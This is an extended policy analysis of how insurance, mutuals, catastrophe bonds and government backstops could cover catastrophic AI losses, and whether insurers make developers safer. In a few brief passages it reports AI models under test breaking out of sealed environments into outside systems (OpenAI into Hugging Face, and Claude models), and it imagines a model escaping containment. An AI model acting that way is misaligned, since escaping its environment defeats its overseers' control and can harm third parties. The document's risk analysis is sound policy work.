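| Hundreds of billions or more | COVID-19: over $10 trillion in the United States | Mainly governments, and only in part |

How large a loss insurers can cover depends on how many companies share it. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion, but that loss was spread across many properties with different insurers. Trout estimates that a single AI developer facing the same bill could have bought at most about $20 billion of cover.

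Losses can also grow after the event. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. They base this estimate on an analogy with modelled cyber catastrophes. In their main historical example, the September 11 attacks, the total cost was by their estimates less than three times the direct loss. They put the lives and property lost at $56 billion in today's money, and the total, including lost output, at about $150 billion.

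### Could insurance make extinction less likely?

No payment could compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that governments could not pay either. A premium or fee could help only beforehand, by giving developers a reason to prevent smaller disasters with the same causes as extinction.

Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to charge developers for the risk of catastrophes that nobody could pay for. Suppose a developer's poor containment creates a 1% yearly chance that a model escapes and shuts down a port, and a 0.001% yearly chance of such a catastrophe. If the government values the catastrophe at $1 trillion, its expected cost is $10 million a year. If courts added $1 billion to the award for a port accident, the developer's expected costs would rise by the same amount, since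 1% of $1 billion is $10 million.

Trout objects that this use of punitive damages might be unconstitutional in the United States, that suitable warning accidents may be hard to find, and that courts would make rough guesses at the probabilities. Trout would instead charge the $10 million in advance, through a compulsory government programme that sets a fee for each large training run. The programme would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays respondents more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. In theory, a respondent who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too.

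AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) makes a similar argument for bonds whose cost to a developer depends on its safety record. Practices that prevent the disasters the bonds cover should also reduce the risk of extinction.

This is plausible where the disasters share a cause. Better containment might prevent both the port accident and something far worse, but a better copyright filter would not prevent a catastrophe. The harder problem is estimating the 0.001%. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. The fee would depend heavily on whom the government asked, so charging some fee is easier to justify than charging any particular amount.

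### The American nuclear scheme

In the 1950s, American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer enough cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 ended the deadlock. Insurers pooled $60 million of cover per accident, and the government promised up to $500 million more.

Reactor owners have since replaced the government as the main source of extra money. The owner of each large reactor now buys $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors, which makes the owners' share about $15 billion. With the insurance and a surcharge for legal costs, the total is roughly $16 billion, close to the figures from the American Nuclear Society and the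 U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Trout and colleagues use an older figure of about $13 billion for the owners' share.

Reactor owners pay their share only after an accident, and in instalments. When the maximum was $121 million per reactor, an owner could owe at most $19 million in one year, according to an older NRC paper. At that rate, victims would wait more than six years for the full amount.

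Trout and colleagues describe the government as the final layer, but according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress would have to approve any further compensation, and the source of the money is unspecified. The government still directly guarantees compensation for accidents at small reactors and some facilities that handle nuclear material. Because the Price-Anderson Act also caps what owners owe, victims of a $100 billion accident at a large reactor would depend on a future vote in Congress for about 84% of their money.

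Congress has not had to vote so far. No American accident, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, has exceeded the insurers' layer, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service paper. In 2024 Congress extended the Act from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). Trout finds that insurers have over time kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. But after adjusting for inflation, they offer little more cover than in 1957.

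If one reactor has an accident, the owners' layer depends on the other 94 still being able to earn money, which isn't certain. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan took all its reactors offline, so owners who had caused no accident also lost income.

The scheme also concentrates liability on the operator. If a faulty valve causes a meltdown, the victims claim through the operator's cover, and the valve maker does not need a separate nuclear policy. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes the same for AI. Developers alone would be liable for defined catastrophes, even if they were not careless, and would have to insure against them. Insurers would no longer have to work out how the developer, the cloud company and the customer might share the blame. But a customer who ignored the developer's warnings might also escape liability.

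### Three German arrangements

German insurers founded their own nuclear pool in 1957, the Deutsche Kernreaktor-Versicherungsgemeinschaft. Germany's Atomic Energy Act does not cap an operator's liability, but it requires operators to show they can pay a set amount, up to €2.5 billion for a power station. The pool insured roughly the first €256 million, and the energy groups that owned the power stations promised to cover the rest for one another. The state promised up to €2.5 billion if that cover failed. Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023.

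Insurers carried about a tenth of the required amount in Germany and carry about 3% in the United States. In both countries, most of the rest was to come from other operators.

German drug makers rely on insurers for more of their cover. A 1976 law, passed after the thalidomide disaster, made them strictly liable but capped that liability. The cap is now €120 million for all the victims of one drug. A drug maker's insurer covers the first part of any loss and passes the rest to the pharmaceutical pool, where insurers and reinsurers share it.

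The cap keeps this liability insurable, but if it is too low, victims are not fully compensated. If one drug injured 1,000 people who were each entitled to €600,000, they would share €120 million and receive €120,000 each, unless they could also prove that the maker was at fault. The pool benefits from covering many drugs that rarely cause harm at the same time. An AI model used by thousands of companies is more like one drug that most of the population takes, because a single flaw could cause many losses at once.

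The third arrangement covers terrorism. German insurers founded Extremus in 2002 to cover properties insured for more than €25 million. It started with €13 billion of cover a year. Insurers and reinsurers provided the first €3 billion, and the federal government guaranteed the other €10 billion for a fee. Demand fell short of expectations, and both amounts have since come down. Extremus pays when a terrorist attack in Germany damages an insured property. That event is much easier to define than a failure by an AI model.

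### Terrorism cover after 2001

American insurers abruptly withdrew cover or charged far more for it. Trout reports that the premium for each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout and colleagues add that banks had required insurance for many loans, so major construction projects stopped when it became unavailable.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government shares the largest losses. Under the version in force since 2020, the government pays only if the treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the act covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses,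 until total insured losses reach $100 billion.

For example, an insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million.

The government charges no premium for this promise, though it can recover some payments afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. In Britain, the state charges for its guarantee. Insurers pay premiums into Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer founded in 1993 after two IRA bombings in London, and Pool Re pays the Treasury.

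Some AI disasters may already qualify for these programmes. CSIS notes that Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018, and that the American programme covers cyberattacks certified as terrorism. If terrorists used an AI model to destroy a factory's equipment, the factory's insurer might receive public money, but not if the model caused the same damage by accident.

### Why nobody built this for pandemics

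Lockdowns hit nearly every business at once, which left few unaffected policyholders to pay for the rest. Many insurers also thought their cover for lost business excluded pandemics, but Trout notes that courts ruled against some of them because the wording was unclear.

In 2020 members of the US Congress proposed a pandemic programme modelled on the terrorism one, with a limit of $750 billion a year. The bill did not pass, and the government supported businesses directly instead. This helped them in 2020 but gave businesses less reason to buy pandemic cover in future, because a company that expects a free rescue gains little from paying a premium. Economists call this charity hazard, and it could affect AI cover too.

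### Matching the structure to the disaster

The nuclear scheme pays people harmed by one operator, while the terrorism programme reimburses many insurers whose customers suffer losses at the same time. An AI catastrophe could require either kind of scheme. If criminals used a model to make a biological weapon, huge numbers of people might sue its developer. If a model miscalculated drug doses at 1,000 hospitals, the claims would be spread across the hospitals' insurers.

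Leung and colleagues concentrate on the hospital type of disaster and list six responses in the order they expect them to form. The first two, developers' contractual promises to their customers and customers' use of more than one model, are already in use and aren't insurance. The promises are narrow. CSIS reports that OpenAI and others protect customers against intellectual property claims, but that OpenAI otherwise caps its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a hospital that paid $200,000 over those months and lost $5 million could recover no more than $200,000.

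The table shows the other four, along with Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, which Leung and colleagues did not rank.

| Structure | Insurability condition it relaxes | What triggers payment | Who bears the cost | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual or joint captive | Affordable premium | Members' claims | Members | Third |
| Reinsurance pool | Independent losses, affordable premium | Total claims from a named provider's failure | Insurers and reinsurers in the pool | Fourth |
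| Catastrophe bond | Limited maximum loss | A measured event, such as an outage, or a total of claims | Investors | Fifth |
| Government backstop | Affordable premium for the largest losses | Official certification and a loss threshold | Taxpayers, unless fees recover it | Sixth |
| Shared residual liability | Limited maximum loss for one developer | A developer cannot pay | Other developers | Not ranked |

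The structures are listed by how easily each could form, not by how much each could pay. The government comes last but has the most money.

### Sharing losses among developers or insurers

Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier AI developers form a mutual to insure one another against catastrophes. Their model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American reactor owners set up. The precedent is imperfect because that insurer pays for its members' own damaged plants and lost output, while the Price-Anderson Act governs claims from the public.

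An AI mutual would also have very few members. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of owing $20 billion. Expected claims are $1 billion a year, or $200 million per member. If the mutual collected only that amount, it would need 20 years of premiums to pay for one accident, and the chance of an accident within those 20 years is about 63%. It would need either a large fund at the start or the right to collect money from members after an accident, as in the nuclear scheme. If the five developers split a $20 billion loss equally, each would owe $4 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but many smaller developers could not.

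A reinsurance pool would combine the losses of several insurers, which helps if their customers use different models. If one insurer's customers mostly use Claude and another's mostly use Gemini, each insurer can help pay the other's claims when one model fails. But if all the insurers have the same mix of customers, each contributes about as much to the pool as it receives. Leung and colleagues also think it would be hard to define which insurers belong in a pool, because so many ordinary policies now involve AI use.

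Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay when a developer cannot. The proposal copies the American guaranty funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Suppose a developer with $10 billion causes $40 billion of damage. Four competitors would have to pay the other $30 billion, in proportion to each one's risk. A formula might approximate that risk from computing power, model size and AI revenue. If the competitors' shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would owe $12 billion, $9 billion, $6 billion and $3 billion.

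The scheme could create moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its competitors have to pay for the damage. Friedman replies that competitors would pay only after the responsible developer had used up its own money, so it would still have everything to lose. Without the scheme, the victims would bear the unpaid $30 billion. Friedman's reply is a good one for a developer that could never have paid the full amount. Friedman also worries about bankrupting a developer close to a safety breakthrough, and so considers having competitors pay earlier, with the payments treated as loans. Paying earlier would bring back some of the moral hazard.

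The proposal's larger weakness is that competitors may be unable to pay after a disaster. A disaster that bankrupts one AI company could drive customers and investors away from the others, and a careful small developer might fail because it owed $3 billion for another company's mistake.

### Catastrophe bonds and the missing trigger

A catastrophe bond brings in money from outside both industries. Investors place, say, $100 million in a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them yearly interest, known as the coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the company releases some or all of the $100 million to pay for it, and the investors lose that amount. If no such disaster happens, the investors get their $100 million back when the bond ends.

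AI Frontiers estimates that investors in catastrophe bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. For $500 million, the developers would pay $50 million a year for an expected annual payout of $10 million. AI Frontiers hopes the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

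*Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (2025) reports that issuers sold a record $17.2 billion of the main type of catastrophe bond in 2024, covering risks from hurricanes to terrorism. A $20 billion bond programme for one AI developer would exceed that total, and would cost the developer between $2 billion and $2.8 billion a year at the suggested coupon.

AI bonds would also give investors less diversification than other catastrophe bonds. An earthquake in Japan has little effect on most of their other investments, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably cause technology shares to fall. AI Frontiers replies that investors could bet against those shares at the same time, but doing so would add to their costs.

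Leung and colleagues explain that these bonds do not yet exist because nobody has agreed on what should trigger a payment. A trigger based on court awards would track the damage closely, but victims might wait years. AI Frontiers suggests a faster trigger, which would pay when an AI system gains access to more than a certain amount of resources without human help. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke out of a sealed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, it touched no customer data. A trigger based on unauthorised access might have released hundreds of millions of dollars for that incident, even though it did little damage. The same trigger would pay nothing if a model gave hospitals the wrong doses without leaving the system it was meant to run in.

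In 2017 the World Bank issued pandemic bonds that would pay out only if an outbreak met set conditions. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few had died in a second country. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only after the virus had spread around the world.

One AI Frontiers article proposes setting money aside when a measured event occurs and releasing it once a court confirms who is liable. That would prevent a payout for a harmless intrusion, but it would still leave the hospital errors uncovered. Another AI Frontiers article adds that investors, like insurers, would lack a record of past losses. The bond proposal suggests that a failure to sell the bonds would be a sign of higher risk than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors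 did not understand the trigger.

### The layered backstop proposed by CSIS

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson. Citing a sketch by Trout and colleagues, it suggests that private insurance pay roughly the first $500 million of losses, an industry fund the next few tens of billions, and the government the rest. The next table assumes a $20 billion industry fund.

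| Total loss | Private cover | Industry fund | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | Nothing |
| $60 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $39.5 billion |
| $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $479.5 billion |

A government guarantee has an expected cost even in years without a disaster, although CSIS argues that a backstop which is never triggered would cost nothing. If the chance of the $500 billion loss is 1 in 1,000 a year, the guarantee is worth about $480 million a year, and providing it free would be a subsidy.

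The government could charge that amount as a fee. Trout and colleagues point out that Price-Anderson has brought the government a modest net income. That is weak evidence that the fees were high enough, because even an insurer that charges too little to cover a rare disaster makes money until the disaster happens. The nuclear fees also depended on a plant's maximum power output, so a safer operator with the same output paid the same fee.

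Leung and colleagues rate moral hazard as highest for a government backstop. Trout replies that governments already end up paying for large disasters, because they cannot credibly refuse to help victims or rescue an essential industry. A formal scheme could at least collect money beforehand and require precautions in return. This reply is convincing for a $500 billion loss but weaker for the $60 billion loss, since a developer with Anthropic's $131 billion could pay the government's $39.5 billion share itself. If Congress copied the nuclear cap on liability, it would relieve the richest developers of losses they could afford. Congress could avoid this by letting the government recover its payments from the developer responsible.

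Defining the trigger is difficult here as well. CSIS wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the combined losses must be and who certifies the event. Otherwise, it warns, litigation could occupy the programme's first decade, much as Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether NotPetya was an act of war. CSIS concedes that the nuclear model fits imperfectly. Reactors are at known sites and a single agency supervises them, while an AI model may be in use at thousands of companies. If 40,000 businesses each lost $1 million over three years, somebody would have to decide which losses came from the same defect. A threshold based on total claims would avoid the need to predict the form of the defect, but it would work only if insurers recorded which model each customer used.

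Some victims would also be in other countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* concludes that when losses exceed what the private sector can pay, only governments or agreements between them can reliably ensure full compensation. A German hospital harmed by an American model could not count on money from an American fund unless the law or a treaty made it eligible. China is building its own state-supported reserves. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies called for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies. CSIS describes the system's purpose as speeding up the adoption of AI.

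The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI needs special help. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyber risks. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary losses, but cyber insurers have never had to pay for a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

CSIS accepts part of their point by proposing to prepare the backstop in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and on which losses insurers exclude. Congress would then decide how large the backstop should be. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, funded the CSIS paper. Fathom has a clearer interest in the paper's separate proposal to license verifiers than in the backstop.

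Leung and colleagues expect a backstop to come last because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. Pool Re and the American terrorism programme both followed attacks. Congress passed Price-Anderson before any major American nuclear accident, but electricity companies were refusing to build reactors without it, so Congress could set conditions in return. AI developers already sell their models without a backstop, so Congress might have to impose fees and safety conditions rather than bargain for them.

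## Does insurance make AI companies more careful?

An insurer that has to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. Some legal scholars therefore hope that insurers will act as private regulators of AI companies, inspecting their systems and refusing to cover dangerous ones. But insurance also leaves the company with less to lose, which gives it less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions outweigh that effect.

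Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million of harm, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. After buying insurance, it takes less care, which raises the chance to 1.3% and the expected harm to $6.5 million. The insurer then inspects its test systems and demands better isolation from the internet. If this cuts the chance to 0.8%, the expected harm falls to $4 million, and insurance has made the public safer. If it cuts the chance only to 1.1%, the expected harm is $5.5 million. The inspection helped, but the public would have been safer without the policy.

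Trout calls the first outcome a "net regulatory effect" and argues that it can occur only where companies take too little care to begin with. If a company already took every precaution worth its cost, an insurer could not improve on that level of care.

The developer must also be liable for the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. If the law doesn't make the developer pay for the $500 million of harm, its liability insurer won't have to pay either, so the insurer has no reason to inspect anything.

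Trout expects insurers to make the most difference to large accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers who get bad answers from a chatbot can switch to a competitor, so the developer has a commercial reason to improve it. The developer doesn't face that pressure if a model escapes during testing and causes a hospital to lose its records, because the hospital was never a customer.

### The case for private regulation

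Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes set safety incentives better than governments. Regulating a company requires finding out what it does, setting a standard and choosing a penalty. In a condensed version published by the Cato Institute, they write that government regulators on average have no advantage in gathering this information and aren't paid for performance. Insurers already study accidents to set their prices, and lose money when they get the risk wrong.

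Insurers have also built safety institutions. In 1894 American property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires caused by new electrical equipment. The laboratory researched the hazards, wrote standards and certified products. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers came to use its mark to decide whether to cover a product, and lawmakers later wrote it into law. A shopkeeper who wanted fire insurance had a reason to buy certified lamps, which gave manufacturers a reason to make them.

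This history shows that insurers can create a standard that companies follow, but not how many fires the standard prevented. Lamps are also easier to certify than AI agents, because a lamp doesn't change after it leaves the laboratory.

Car insurance provides better data. Car insurers fund a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and attribute much of the improvement to design changes prompted by the ratings. A carmaker that pays for such research may see its competitors copy the results, whereas an insurer with customers in every make of car benefits whichever manufacturer improves. Three large insurers with 80% of the market could also agree to share the cost more easily than millions of drivers.

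Medical insurers achieved something similar by sharing claims. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, they worked with the American Society of Anesthesiologists to study confidential claims files and recommend safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The figures don't separate the effect of the discounts from that of the medical advice, which anaesthetists also had professional reasons to follow.

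### Why insurers may not bother

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical. One of their arguments, as Trout presents it, is that competition discourages insurers from investing in prevention. Suppose an insurer spends $1.5 million fixing a customer's computer network, which cuts expected claims from $3 million to $2 million a year. The insurer needs the customer to stay for 18 months to recover its money. But most policies last a year, and at renewal a rival that spent nothing on the network can offer a price based on the lower risk.

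Insurers can also reduce what they pay without reducing harm. Trout cites research finding that employment liability insurers mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits instead of helping them treat workers fairly. Other researchers found that insurers covering directors and officers often failed to take steps that could limit corporate misconduct. A study of traffic deaths found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, so customers can drive less carefully even when the industry has good safety research.

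Both sides agree that insurance sometimes reduces harm, and according to Trout even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing it. They mostly disagree about how often insurance has this effect.

Research on pollution insurance suggests that whether insurance reduces harm depends on the size of the accident. In Trout's summary, cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes appears to make it worse, or at best reduces it slightly, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to reduce the harm they cause. An insurer can absorb small claims and raise its prices later, but one very large claim may threaten its survival, so it is more willing to pay for inspections when it covers large accidents.

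### What nuclear insurers did before and after Three Mile Island

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides reactor owners' liability cover, employs nuclear engineers who inspect each plant and rate it. Premiums can differ by up to about 40% depending on these inspections. The ratings correlate with reports by the federal regulator and with a safety index that the industry mostly keeps private. This correlation is good evidence that the insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, but weaker evidence that charging higher premiums makes plants safer, because owners may not fix the dangers that inspectors find.

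Reactor owners already had this insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Afterwards they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. They also formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout thinks the reforms show that mutuals are better than investor-owned insurers at getting competitors to cooperate.

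The institute still relied on the government when persuasion failed. In one case Trout describes, the institute leaked damaging information to the federal regulator and so got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But the accident also led to tougher federal regulation and frightened the reactors' owners. Insurers contributed to the improvement, though nobody can say how much of it would have happened without them.

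A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal failings at both companies. The two companies settled after other reactor owners pressed them to, which limited what the public could learn. If AI developers insured one another, they too might prefer to keep an accident quiet.

### Why cyber insurers changed so little

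In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The government hoped insurers would identify the best security measures and reward customers for adopting them, much as fire insurers do with sprinklers.

Schwarcz, an insurance law professor, and Wolff, a cybersecurity policy researcher, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that cyber insurance has largely failed to make companies more secure. They argue that insurers rely on questionnaires that miss how companies use their security tools. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Because insurers find security hard to assess, most set premiums by revenue and industry. A retailer that spends an extra $20,000 on security might therefore pay the same $50,000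 premium as a retailer of the same size that doesn't.

Better inspections would cost insurers money and annoy their customers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that brokers and clients have pressed insurers to keep assessments light, and that many insurers have complied for fear of losing business.

Insurers don't always learn from accidents either. After a break-in, the lawyers an insurer supplies may not want anyone to record which safeguards the customer had, because people suing the customer could obtain the record. Having no record lowers the customer's legal risk but deprives the insurer of evidence about which safeguards work.

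Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with generative AI and AI agents, where there is even less agreement about the best safeguards. They make an exception for self-driving cars, since crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to build reliable models.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and broadly agree on some basic requirements. Trout also argues that even crude prices can restrain AI companies. If a developer that deploys its models twice as widely pays about twice the premium, it has a reason to expand more slowly, which would help if competition is pushing developers to release models too quickly. But this pricing gives the developer no reason to choose the safer of two models with the same number of users.

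### Safer customers or better selection?

The best cyber insurers have loss ratios more than 20 percentage points below the market's, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of that gap to better technical checks. Luck could also explain part of the gap, and so could selection, because insurers that check applicants carefully may simply avoid the risky ones.

Suppose 2,000 companies each pay a premium of $100,000 a year. Half have good security and expected annual claims of $30,000 each; the other half have poor security and expected annual claims of $70,000 each. The market's loss ratio is 50%. One insurer learns to tell the groups apart and accepts only companies with good security.

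| | Expected claims | Premiums | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective insurer | $30 million | $100 million | 30% |
| All other insurers | $70 million | $100 million | 70% |
| Whole market | $100 million | $200 million | 50% |

The selective insurer beats the market by 20 percentage points, but no company has become safer, and total claims are the same as before.

Comparisons between insured and uninsured companies have a similar weakness. If insurers turn away applicants with poor security, insured companies should suffer fewer losses than uninsured ones, even if no company improved its security to get a policy. Companies that choose to buy insurance may also be more worried about attacks and better prepared for them.

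A study of American drivers separated the two effects. Trout reports that safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and that those who agreed then became 30% safer still. Anyone who only compared monitored drivers with the rest would have attributed both differences to monitoring. AI insurers could follow the same customers before and after they buy cover, but they would first need a measure of safety as simple as how often a driver brakes hard.

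### Trout's proposal for frontier developers

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier developers more careful, but probably won't unless the government intervenes. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but says the research was finished before the job began and that AIUC did not fund it.

The proposal would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each policy would have a limit of at least about $2 billion. Insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from biological and other weapons of mass destruction, or failures caused by the widespread use of AI agents. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive insurer that covers only its owner, because the captive's inspectors would ultimately answer to the executives who decide when to release a model.

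Trout prefers this to requiring many developers and deployers to buy smaller policies of perhaps $100 million. Insurers selling those smaller policies would probably compete on price, wait for claims and spend little time on each customer. With a few very large policies, they would have more to lose from each customer and more reason to study it closely. Trout's employer sells limits of up to $50 million for AI agents, so it might gain more from the broader mandate that Trout rejects.

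Insurers may all be unwilling to sell a $2 billion policy. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, and thinks they probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million. The government could encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members. If the developers refused, the government could make insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that the ordinary market won't accept. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and probably spend less on prevention.

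Premiums alone would have little influence on the richest developers. A policy with a $2 billion limit would cost $200 million a year if the premium were 10% of the limit. A 40% discount for excellent safety, about the largest difference in the nuclear market, would save $80 million. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in that much roughly every ten hours. A developer would be very unlikely to delay an important model by a month to earn the discount.

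The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter much more, because a developer could not legally operate without a policy. But this would make the insurer a licensing authority, as Faure and Li feared compulsory insurance would do in Europe. If the insurer were a mutual, the developers would be licensing one another. Trout argues that no single member could control the board. However, the members would share an interest in approving new models quickly, and a start-up might complain that its competitors had refused it cover to keep it out of the market. Insurers are exempt from much of US federal competition law but may not take part in a boycott, so the mutual could not turn away developers arbitrarily.

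### Could an insurer set useful conditions?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price the risk of an individual AI company. Trout largely accepts this but argues that insurers can instead require precautions before they sell a policy. For example, they could require protection against prompt injection, in which attackers use hidden instructions.

Setting conditions for coverage works best against known weaknesses. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, an insurer could have required Anthropic to prove that its test networks were disconnected from the internet. That check would be worthwhile even without knowing the exact probability of another break-in. An insurer would find it much harder to write a condition that stops a model from pursuing its task recklessly, because researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that.

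A specialised insurer could hire people who understand frontier models, but most of them work for the developers. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done in similar programmes. This would give the insurer the expertise, though a borrowed engineer might hesitate to fail a model from a company that might later employ them.

### Would insurance displace regulation?

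Governments might put off regulating AI if they expected insurers to do the job. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this happened in cybersecurity, where officials wasted years waiting for insurers to collect the data. California passed the first American data breach notification law in 2002, but Congress did not require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

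Trout takes the concern seriously but notes that private and public rules can support each other. Car insurers campaigned to make airbags compulsory, and the nuclear industry's inspectors could threaten to involve the federal regulator. This could also happen with AI if lawmakers required incident reports as well as insurance. Insurers could use the reports to set better prices, and regulators would not depend on insurers for information.

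In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made some developers liable for harm caused by their models. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, instead requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. The act caps fines at $1 million, even if an incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it doesn't require developers to buy insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff welcome the emphasis on reporting. Trout also supports it but wants developers to be strictly liable for catastrophes, so that insurers have a reason to prevent the harm as well as record it.

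### Would insurers lobby for weaker rules?

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a larger stake in AI law, and they might lobby to reduce what developers owe. Trout thinks this danger is limited. Lawyers for injured people lobby too, and American courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured. A study of changes to American liability law in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence.

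The point about larger awards weakens Trout's case, because an insurer facing higher payments gains more from lobbying against them. Insurance Europe also campaigned against the EU's AI Liability Directive, even though it had no insurance mandate to defend. But insurers don't oppose every strict rule. An airbag requirement reduces injuries and therefore claims, whereas a rule that makes it easier to sue increases claims from the same number of accidents. Insurers of AI developers would probably support the first kind of rule and resist the second.

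Whether insurance makes AI companies more careful could depend on the liability rule. If developers owed damages only when they were careless, courts would probably judge them against the rest of the industry. A single insurer covering all of them could then save money by keeping the industry's standards low, and might oppose a new safeguard that made its other customers look negligent. Strict liability would remove that incentive, since the insurer would have to pay for an accident regardless of the industry's usual practice.
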